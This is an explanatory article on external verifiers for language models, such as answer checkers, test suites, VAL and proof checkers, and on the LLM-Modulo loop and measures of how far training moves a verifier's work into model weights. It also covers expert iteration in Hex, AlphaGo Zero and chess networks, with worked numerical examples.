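# Moving external verifiers into model weights through training on their feedback

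## External verifiers and why language models are said to need them

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the surrounding program draws one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and normally leave alone afterwards. In much of that training, the model learns to predict the distribution of each token in existing text from the tokens before it (Kambhampati 2024, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*). Nothing in this procedure checks the finished text against the rules of its subject, so a proof with a false step can read as fluently as a valid one.

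An external verifier is a program, separate from the model, that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a verdict, sometimes with reasons. The model acts as the generator, which proposes answers, plans, moves or programs, and the two together form a hybrid system. Engineers can run the verifier whenever someone uses the model, to keep wrong proposals from reaching the user. They can also use its verdicts in training to update the weights, so that the model proposes better solutions when no verifier is present. How much of the verifier's work training can move into the network is an open question, and it bears on an older dispute over whether language models can plan and reason at all.

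### Three kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. For mathematics problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used a rule-based checker that extracts the boxed answer at the end of the solution and tests whether it equals the reference answer as a number or a fraction. Such a checker ignores the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out will pass.

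A test suite runs the model's program on inputs written by a programmer and compares the results with the expected outputs. A simulator applies the model's proposed actions to a simulated game or warehouse and records the result. Neither method requires knowing a solution in advance, only how a good one behaves. But a test suite has a finite number of cases, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives weak test cases as its example of how a wrong solution can pass an automatic check.

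Proof checkers and plan validators determine conclusively whether a proof or plan is correct. Lean, a proof checker, confirms that every step of a formal proof follows by the rules of its logic. VAL, a plan validator, reads a description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that lists the facts true at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. VAL checks the first action's preconditions against the starting facts, applies its effects, does the same for each later action, and then checks the resulting facts against the goal. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) calls VAL an exact validator for this reason. VAL is also a simulator, but a single run covers every case because the world in this kind of planning is deterministic and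 has one starting state.

For some problems, the complete checking procedure is only a few lines long. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) checked graph colourings with one loop over the connections, testing that no two connected points shared a colour. To check answers to the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 from four given numbers, they evaluated the expression.

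A verifier that runs a fixed, correct procedure is exact. A learned verifier is a trained network that estimates correctness. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, a language model scores candidate solutions.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can err in two directions. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong proposal, and complete if it never rejects a correct one. Write C(x, y) for "y is a correct solution to problem x" and V(x, y) for "the verifier accepts y as a solution to x". Then, for all x and y:

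- soundness: V(x, y) implies C(x, y)
- completeness: C(x, y) implies V(x, y)

Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve, since a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, came fairly close to rejecting everything when Stechly and colleagues used it to judge graph colourings, turning down 113 of 118 correct ones.

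Both definitions depend on C, the specification of what counts as correct, and most problems with verifiers come from this dependence. VAL is sound and complete relative to its PDDL description. If the description omits fuel consumption, VAL will accept a plan that would leave a real truck without fuel. Similarly, a proof checker certifies the theorem as someone typed it, which may not be the theorem they meant.

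A test suite with correct expected outputs is complete, meaning it rejects no correct program, at least for tasks where each input has one right output. It isn't sound, because a wrong program may pass the chosen tests. An answer key is also unsound as a test of the whole solution, and it can be incomplete if the extraction rule fails to read a correct answer in an unexpected format. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the verifier in mathematics and code as exact, which is true of the procedure, but the specification behind it may not capture what the user wanted.

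An incomplete verifier may do little damage in practice. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate checker for each theorem. These checkers rely on heuristics and finite simplifications, so they are incomplete in theory. The researchers audited the checkers' decisions on real model outputs and traced no case to a faulty checker. The audit covered only the outputs that came up, and a generator trained for longer might produce different ones.

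Planning researchers use "sound" and "complete" to describe planners as well as verifiers, which can be confusing. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a sound planner produces only valid plans, and a complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model alone guarantees neither property. Filtering its output with the plan validator VAL makes the combined system sound but does not improve its completeness.

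### The LLM-Modulo architecture

The argument that language models will always need such a filter grew out of planning tests. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 problems like those used in planning competitions. Averaged over the domains, about 12% of its plans ran without error and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, GPT-4 solved about 34% of the problems, while 39 of 50 human volunteers solved the single problem each was given. The researchers then disguised the names, so that "pick up" became "attack", a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 1 problem in 600. Models released since 2023 do far better.

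From such results Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, concluded that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, and they proposed a hybrid system for using them anyway. They call it LLM-Modulo, after a technique in automated logic that joins a general solver to specialist ones. It works as a loop:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan. Beforehand it may help the user fill gaps in the problem statement.
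2. A translation step, which the model can also perform, puts the plan into the format that each critic reads.
3. A bank of critics examines the plan. Hard critics check correctness, including whether the actions are executable and whether time and resources suffice; VAL can fill this role, and so can unit tests or a simulator. Soft critics assess style or fit with the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
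4. A critic that rejects the plan returns feedback. This ranges from a bare "no" to one error, a full list of errors, or a suggested repair.
5. A controller merges the feedback into a new prompt, and the model writes another candidate. The controller may pass criticisms on in turn, summarise them, or vary the prompt to draw out a different sort of plan.
6. When at least all the hard critics accept, the system releases the plan.

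People help write the domain description and settle the problem statement, but Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the loop because someone who knows the answer and prompts repeatedly may steer the model towards it without noticing. The combined system's soundness comes from the hard critics, and its completeness depends on the model eventually generating a correct candidate.

### A block-stacking example

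*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) prints the rules of Blocksworld in full. A hand holds one block at a time. The hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing sits on top of it. It can set the held block on the table or on another clear block. "Pick up" means lifting a block from the table, and "unstack" means lifting it from another block.

Valmeekam and colleagues reproduce a run of GPT-4 with VAL on a block-stacking problem. It starts with a tower of yellow, red, orange and blue blocks, from top to bottom. The goal is to have red on yellow and yellow on blue.

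GPT-4's first plan began by unstacking the red block from the orange one. The plan validator VAL rejected it at step 1 and reported that red was not clear, as the step required, because yellow was on top of it. After that message was added to the prompt, GPT-4 produced a second plan that removed yellow first but later put orange on red and then tried to pick up red, so VAL rejected it at step 7.

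The first six steps of the fourth plan take the tower apart and leave all four blocks on the table. Steps 7 and 8 put red on yellow, and step 9 picks up yellow, which is illegal because red is now on it. The plan contains the ten actions of a correct solution, but the last two pairs are in the wrong order, since yellow has to go onto blue before red goes onto yellow. GPT-4 didn't correct the order on its next try. By the seventh plan every action was legal, but the final tower was wrong, and VAL reported unmet goal conditions instead of an unmet precondition. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) lists one other type of VAL feedback, for an action with an illegal parameter.

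The system would not have output any of the seven plans, which is all that soundness guarantees. GPT-4 reached a valid plan within 15 rounds on 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems, after 3.7 rounds on average. It managed 35 of 50 in a package-delivery domain and 5 of 50 in Blocksworld with disguised names. Kambhampati and colleagues report the first Blocksworld result as an improvement to 82%. But Valmeekam and colleagues had picked those 50 problems from ones GPT-4 had already failed, so 82% is a recovery rate, not a score on the whole domain.

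Retrying without criticism produced much of the improvement. Stechly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same prompt up to 15 times, with no feedback, and stopped when a sound verifier accepted an answer. On 100 problems per domain, accuracy rose from 5% to 28% in the Game of 24, from 16% to 40% in graph colouring, and from 40% to 68% in Blocksworld. With feedback on the first error, over the same number of rounds, accuracy reached 38%, 37% and 87% respectively. Beyond retrying alone, feedback helped clearly in Blocksworld, somewhat in the Game of 24, and not in graph colouring.

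The Blocksworld figures also show a limit of the loop, which can only succeed if the model proposes a correct plan. If GPT-4 had had the same 40% chance on every problem, 15 independent tries would have solved practically all of them, since 1 − 0.6¹⁵ is above 0.999. The actual figure was 68%, so for roughly a third of the problems the model seldom or never proposed a correct plan.

### The skeptical claim and the reply

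Skeptics take these results to show that the competence lies in the verifier. On this view, a language model recombines pieces of its training text into plausible guesses, a process Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, and the verifier establishes which guesses are valid plans. Kambhampati argues that fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems may well improve its guesses, but that it only converts planning into retrieval from memory and doesn't prove that the model can plan. Skeptics still consider models very good at producing ideas, and say engineers should use them for that and leave certification to programs with guarantees of correctness.

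The reply is that a verifier's verdict can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of the model's answers and returns a reward, and training raises the probability of outputs that earn it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* credits this method with the recent progress of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. If the trained model can then do some of the verifier's work on its own, the change in its weights is an internalization. The component gap, which is the model's performance with the external component minus the performance of the same weights without it, measures what has not been internalized. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that developers could in principle train a model to verify plans if they gave up guaranteed soundness. Proponents can also point to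 planning scores. Corrêa and colleagues gave models 360 new competition-style problems with no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner. When all names were replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. They still ran every plan through an external verifier, VAL, and discarded the ones that failed. They think GPT-5's training for reasoning problems likely explains its jump over earlier GPT models, though they ran no experiment to isolate that cause. The component gap also varies between models. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), an external PDDL pipeline added almost nothing to Gemini 3 Flash on the PlanBench planning problems but a great deal to GPT-5.4.

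## Four things a network can learn from a verifier

"Internalizing a verifier" can refer to four separate abilities, so two models can show the same component gap for different reasons. A network may propose answers that pass more often (proposing), predict the verdict on a given answer (judging), carry out the check itself step by step (simulating), or learn when to call an external checker (calling). Training on a verifier's feedback can teach calling, even though calling moves none of the check into the weights. You can't tell from a higher score for the whole system which of the four improved.

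The Game of 24 is a puzzle small enough to show all four. The player must make 24 from four numbers, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For 3, 3, 8, 8, one solution is 8/(3 − 8/3). Subtracting 8/3 from 3 leaves 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24.

The checking program in *interwhen* (2026) tests whether the expression uses all four numbers exactly once and whether it evaluates to 24. A program that skipped the first test would accept 12 + 12 and be unsound. The second test needs exact fractions because ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, gives 23.99999999999999 for 8/(3 − 8/3). A program that checked for exact equality would reject this correct answer. Stechly and colleagues used SymPy, an algebra library that works in exact fractions.

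### Proposing and judging

A network proposes well if it writes a valid expression when given 3, 3, 8, 8. Its success rate without the component measures this ability. The exact checker still marks the answers, but only after the model has finished, so no verdict reaches the model.

A network can propose an answer without doing any arithmetic. It may have seen the string 8/(3 − 8/3) often enough in training to reproduce it whenever those four numbers come up, and still answer "no" when asked whether the expression equals 24. Real models show a milder split between solving and judging. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training three small models only to solve mathematics problems changed their accuracy at judging solutions by between −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points. Training the models only to judge, however, made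 them about as good at solving as ordinary training did.

To test judging, an experimenter shows the network finished expressions, some right and some wrong, and compares its verdicts with the checker's. In the tests by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the correct verdict on 87.0% of 4,100 expressions. But 3,071 of the expressions were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 74.9%. The two error rates are more informative. GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of the wrong expressions and rejected 20.7% of the correct ones.

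A network can also learn to judge answers from surface cues. For example, four small numbers joined by plus signs rarely reach 24, and a network that has learned many such patterns will beat chance without evaluating anything. Such a network may be unable to produce a solution.

### Simulating

A network simulates the verifier when it works through the check as the program would. For 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3), it computes 8/3, then 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, then 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24, and then compares the result with the target and counts the numbers used. The right measure is whether the intermediate steps are exact, because the final verdict can be right by luck or wrong because of one small slip. A network that rounds 1/3 to 0.33 gets 8 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 24.24 and rejects the correct answer.

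A network that evaluates every expression perfectly may still be poor at finding one that works. In principle it could try every possible expression, but it may have neither the space to write them all out nor any tendency to do so. Good simulation doesn't guarantee good judging either, even though only the comparison with 24 remains. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to evaluate expressions that equal 24, it computed 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it rejected at least 2.5% of them after computing the right value.

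Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a network makes this comparison in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on CountDown, a relative of 24 in which the target changes from puzzle to puzzle, and rewarded correct final answers and a fixed output format. The trained model writes out one attempt after another and marks each as a success or a failure, for example by writing "(not 28)" after a failed one. Lee and colleagues traced the marking to attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information forward from earlier text, and in particular to heads that attend to the target number in the question. Disabling as few as three of the 576 heads stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. By adding a suitable vector to the network's internal state, they could also make it report a solution it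 hadn't found.

That experiment covers only the last step of the check, since the model does its arithmetic in the written attempts. Lee and colleagues also found similar components in the model before any reinforcement learning, so we can't credit the verifier's feedback with creating them.

### Calling

A network calls a program well if it answers 6, 6, 6, 6 directly, because 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24, and passes 3, 3, 8, 8 to the program if it can't solve that set reliably. A network with only this ability would pass on all the hard sets and no others, and would fail those sets without the program.

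Measuring the quality of these decisions requires knowing which calls the model needed. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, forced each model to answer without tools and counted a task as needing one if the model failed. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state just before it began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The models chose when to call tools much less accurately than this signal would allow. Over 2,250 tasks they made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

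A single failure is weak evidence that a model needs to call a tool, because it may succeed on the next try. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) therefore estimates unaided ability from 1,024 attempts and treats fewer calls as appropriate where that ability is higher. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) scores unnecessary calls and missing calls separately, so a model that always calls the tool can't appear well calibrated on a test full of hard tasks. The correct decisions also change during training. Once a network has learned to solve 3, 3, 8, 8 by itself, it no longer needs to call the tool for that problem.

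### A network that has memorized every verdict

Suppose the cards run from 1 to 13, with the jack, queen and king worth 11, 12 and 13. Ignoring order, four cards can show 1,820 sets of numbers. According to the puzzle site 4 Numbers, 1,362 of them, or 74.84%, can make 24, and the only way to find this out is to check every set. A program can do this by trying each order of the numbers (up to 24), each choice of three operations (64) and each way of placing the brackets (5), for at most 7,680 expressions per set.

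A network could train on this program's verdicts until it had stored all 1,820, which would fit in 228 bytes. It would then predict perfectly whether a set can make 24, but it wouldn't check anything. For 3, 3, 8, 8 it would hold only a "yes", so it couldn't write down 8/(3 − 8/3) or show any steps. Storing a verdict for each individual expression would take at most about 14 million entries, which is still small next to the billions of weights in a language model.

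For anyone who plays only with these cards, the network is as good as the search program, since the network is sound and complete for the deck. Kambhampati's objection that fine-tuning merely turns planning into retrieval would make no practical difference to such a player until a 14 appears. The program can solve 1, 1, 8, 14 by addition without any change to its code, but the network has no entry for that set, so its answer is a guess.

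Researchers have run tests of this sort on models that propose solutions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on puzzles that counted jacks, queens and kings as 10, then tested them on puzzles with at least one of these cards at its new value of 11, 12 or 13. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) included a test set in which every puzzle had at least one number from 14 to 19. Success on such puzzles is good evidence against pure memorization, but failure is harder to interpret. Larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, so even a network that computes its answers would lose accuracy if its arithmetic were imprecise.

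### Working out the component gap

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tracked the component gap, accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it, through the training of models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. To see how the gap can change, take a model that solves puzzles of 24 with and without a checking program:

| | With checker | Without checker | Gap |
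|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After training | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Change | +0.05 | +0.30 | −0.25 |

The full system improved by only 0.05, but the network alone improved by 0.30. Most of what the checker used to contribute to the score now comes from the weights. Both columns are needed to see this, because the gap between them would also have shrunk to 0.05 if the network alone had stayed at 0.50 and the full system had dropped to 0.55.

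The example measures proposing. The network may now find valid expressions on its first attempt, or it may check its attempts in its written reasoning, and the gap is the same either way. Telling which it does requires the separate tests for judging and simulating.

The gap is also a net figure. Ma and colleagues split it into gains, the problems that the model solves only with the component, and harms, the problems that it solves only without it. Suppose that the trained model in the table solves 80 of 100 puzzles alone. With the checker, it might solve 12 of the other 20 but lose 7 of the original 80, perhaps by misreading the program's output. It would then solve 85, a gap of only 0.05, even though the checker fixed 12 failures. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) observed this kind of cancellation with web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and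 0.86 when it had to search every time, but would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only where searching helped. Nobody could follow that last policy in practice, because it requires seeing both outcomes first.

Testing a model "without the component" can mean removing every mention of the tool from the prompt, or leaving its description in place and blocking its use. For one of their models, Ma and colleagues measured 61.2% accuracy with the tool, 53.0% with every mention removed, and 40.0% with its use blocked, so the gap is 8.2 or 21.2 points depending on the method. They prefer removing the mentions, because a model is at an artificial disadvantage when its prompt describes a tool it can't use.

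### Gaps that close without internalization

If a test contains only easy sets like 6, 6, 6, 6, a model will score close to 1.00 with or without a checker. The gap is then near zero because the scores can't go much higher, and it may well reappear on harder sets like 3, 3, 8, 8. The gap can never exceed the model's failure rate when working alone, so in the example above it could be at most 0.20 after training. Dividing the gap by that failure rate allows for this limit and gives the net share of failures that the checker fixes. In the example, this share falls from 0.30/0.50, or 60%, to 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Some of that fall may occur because the puzzles the model still can't solve are likely to be the hardest for the checker to help with too.

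A gap also closes when the model stops using the component. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral's 24-billion-weight model the option of a web search on questions about people, places and other named things. It never searched, and it scored 0.70 with or without the option. When forced to search, it scored 0.83. Ma and colleagues inspected 100 questions that one model, after training with the image tool, got wrong without calling it. They judged that the model should have called the tool on 82 of them. Recording how often the model calls the component, and adding a condition in which it must, shows whether a gap closed for this reason.

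Memorizing test items raises a model's score without the component only on those items. The risk is considerable with the puzzle of 24, because researchers have drawn on the same public list of 1,362 games. *RLSF* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model on games 800 to 900 of the list and testing it on games 901 to 1,000, which Stechly and colleagues also used for testing. Keeping the two ranges apart prevents leakage during fine-tuning, but the model's original training text may have included the whole list with solutions. Stechly and colleagues preferred tasks for which experimenters can generate new problems, and the supply of new sets soon runs out with numbers up to 13. Experimenters can get more sets by using larger numbers, or they can keep the numbers small and change the target, for example from 24 to 22, which makes the memorized solutions useless.

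## Expert iteration: training a network to imitate its own search

A network could memorize every verdict in the puzzle of 24, but not in a sizeable board game. Hex on a 9×9 board has 81 cells, each empty, black or white, which allows up to 3⁸¹ arrangements, or about 4 × 10³⁸. A network that plays well in new positions must have learned something more general than a list of verdicts. The external component here is a search program, which uses the rules to try continuations and score finished games. A good search plays better than the network that guides it, and expert iteration trains the network to pick the search's moves without searching.

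Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method and named the network the apprentice and the search the expert. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
2. In each position the expert, a tree search that uses the apprentice as its guide, works out which moves are best.
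3. A new apprentice trains on these positions, with the expert's choices as its target.
4. The new apprentice takes over as the guide, which makes the expert stronger.

The expert's lead over the apprentice limits how much the apprentice can improve in one round, and how much of that improvement it achieves depends on how well it imitates the expert.

### The Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Anthony and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search as the expert. This search simulates many games from the current position, sends more simulations to moves that have done well, and plays the move it visited most. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and at first used no network. Once a simulation left the part of the tree already built, both sides moved at random to the end of the game, and Hex's winning rule,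 an exact verifier, determined the result.

They first tested imitation alone and compared two training targets: the single move the search chose, and the share of visits it gave each move. After training on 100,000 positions, the two networks mispredicted the search's move at similar rates, 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network trained on visit shares was 50 points stronger (±13) on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. When the search divides its visits between two good moves, training on visit shares penalizes the network only slightly for preferring the less visited one, so the network loses less accuracy on choices that matter.

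Training on three more batches of 100,000 positions added 120 Elo. The network then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, closing the component gap for this expert. One pass through the network was now about as strong as a search with 10,000 random playouts.

The gap between the network and the search reopened as soon as the network began to guide it, because the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. Doubling the unguided search's simulations had given a win rate of only 56%.

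Anthony and colleagues then compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning that uses no search and raises the probability of moves that led to wins. Both started from the same network. Over five runs of each method, expert iteration learned stronger play faster and varied little between runs. They credit the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the network from adapting too closely to its current opponent.

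In a longer run, they added a value estimate to the network and generated another 7.4 million expert moves. Late apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds. The final expert, which combined the network with search, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a leading Hex program, when both used 10,000 iterations, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. They couldn't obtain MoHex 2.0, a stronger version, for testing.

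### The search in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, independently developed the same loop for Go and trained it with roughly 100,000 times as much computation. DeepMind (2017) described the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, as its own teacher. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that takes a position s and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the outcome between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).

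For every move a in every position s that it has reached, the search stores a visit count N(s, a), a mean value Q(s, a), and the prior P(s, a), which is the network's probability for the move. Each simulation has three phases:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a) until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree.
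2. Evaluation. The network runs once on the new position. It returns a value v and the priors for the moves available there.
3. Backup. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the mean of all the evaluations made below it.

The exploration bonus is

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where the sum runs over all moves b from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move with a high prior starts with a large bonus, which shrinks as visits to that move accumulate. The search therefore follows the network's preferences early on and its own accumulated evaluations later.

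After 1,600 simulations, the search returns a probability π for each move, proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ). When the temperature τ is 1, π is the move's share of visits. When τ is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the most visited move. During training, the program also mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that the search may try moves to which the network gives low probability.

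Each position from self-play then gives one training example (s, π, z), where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the real result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third discourages large weights θ, with k set to 0.0001.

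*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. The loss kept its form, but z could now also be 0, for a draw. AlphaGo Zero had used a new network to generate games only after it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated one network continually. In 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

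### One update with numbers

Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 16 visits, and c = 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so move B's bonus is 0.2 × 4 / 3 ≈ 0.27.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.3 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The next simulation goes through B, even though the network preferred A. If the network evaluates the resulting position at 0.60 for the player choosing between A and B, B's mean value rises from 0.30 to (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.60)/3 = 0.40.

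If A has 20 of 100 visits, B has 70 and C has 10, then with τ = 1 the training target is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The target for B is 0.7, while the network's prior was 0.2. The policy term of the loss is 1.39, and its minimum for this target is 0.80.

The network computes its probabilities from one raw score per move. The slope of the policy term with respect to each score is p − π, which here is +0.3 for A, −0.5 for B and +0.2 for C. With a step size of 1, subtracting each slope from its score changes the probabilities from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 to about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. If the player to move went on to win and the network had estimated v = 0.1, the value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training also raises v.

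In the next search of this position, B's bonus starts about 1.7 times as large. The search needs fewer visits to find B again and can use the saved visits to look further ahead. Real updates are much smaller than this one, and each averages over 2,048 positions.

### Why a round helps, and where the network stops

The search uses information about a position that the network lacks. It applies the rules to find out where each move leads, and averages many evaluations of later positions, which are often easier to judge than the current one. Silver and colleagues describe the loop as policy iteration, in which the search improves on the network's policy and training then fits the network to the improved policy. The value estimates improve too, because the network trains on finished games scored by the rules.

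A round can fail. If v is badly wrong about a type of position, the search will visit the wrong moves too often, and the network will copy them until results of real games correct v. AlphaGo Zero used test games to guard against bad rounds. Anthony and colleagues, like the AlphaZero team, found they didn't need such a test.

If the search returned exactly the network's own probabilities, p − π would be zero and the policy would have nothing left to learn there. That doesn't happen everywhere, because one set of weights has to serve every position. Suppose two positions are so similar that the network gives the same output for both, but the search assigns a certain move 0.7 of its visits in the first and 0.1 in the second. If both positions come up equally often, the best the network can do is give the move 0.4 in both. The search can treat them differently because it makes 1,600 passes through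 the network for each position, while the network alone makes one. And as the Hex experiments showed, any improvement in the network also improves the search it is trained to imitate.

### How much strength stays in the search

Silver and colleagues trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days, over 29 million games, and then tested its network in a tournament with and without search. Without search, the network played its most probable move and had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, at 5 seconds per move, it had a rating of 5,185. By the usual formula, that gap of 2,130 points means the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

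Yet the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using its own search on 176 graphics processors. Training had brought a network that makes one pass per move close to the strength of that whole hybrid system.

The gap is smaller in chess, though the ratings are not comparable with those in Go. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open engine built on AlphaZero's method. Each played in three forms:

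| Engine | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Without search, AlphaZero's policy loses 693 Elo points and Leela's loses 566. The value player does better than the policy player, but it chooses a move by evaluating the positions that legal moves lead to, so it still needs the rules to look one move ahead. The AlphaZero team warns that frequent draws compress Elo differences in high-level chess.

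Ruoss and colleagues also tried plain distillation, in which the teacher never changes. They used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games and trained a 270-million-weight network to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorization can't be the main explanation. In the tournament, the network's rating was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish. They conclude that perfect distillation is not yet possible.

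Stronger networks have followed. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the Leela team aimed for playing strength rather than fidelity to a teacher. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a later Leela network, plays at grandmaster level with its policy alone. BT4 won all five games in the paper's own match, but this is weaker evidence because its only opponent was rated a little over 2100, well below grandmaster strength.

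### Trading training for search

A developer can get stronger play from more training or from more search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between the two in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played them against one another. He then varied the search during play on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is one position in the search tree.

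With ten times the training compute, an agent could play equally well using about one fifteenth of the search compute. This pattern continued down to a single-node search, which is the raw network. For a network of fixed size, ten times the training would cut a 512-node search to about 34 nodes, and about 200 times the training would cut it to a single node, if the rate held that far.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, so he was surprised that training could replace it so easily. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move for one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. The result also comes from a small game, in which the best agents on a 9×9 board matched a program that plays perfectly, so the network without search had a ceiling it could reach. The training compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with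 each step in board size, and at that rate replacing search with training soon takes a great deal of compute.

Nobody has established a comparable trade-off rate for language models. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no universal law for computation used while answering. It explains that the methods differ too much and that the benefit depends on the difficulty of the problem and the accuracy of the feedback.

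### Look-ahead inside chess networks

A network that plays well without search might be recognizing patterns, or it might be doing some searching internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs of internal search in Leela's policy network. Leela processes the board as 64 squares, so researchers can examine its internal state for each square at each layer. They changed a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the internal state of one square from the altered run into the normal one. The effect on the network's choice of move was unusually large when they copied the state of the square where the player's following move would land, two plies later. A simple classifier could also predict that future move from the network's internal state. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025)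 continued the work on the same network, which has about 109 million weights.

Internal look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, however. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the move that Leela's network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. Playing strength rises with depth, reaching 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the end. But in many puzzles, a middle layer prefers the winning move and the network's final choice is a different move. They found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules.

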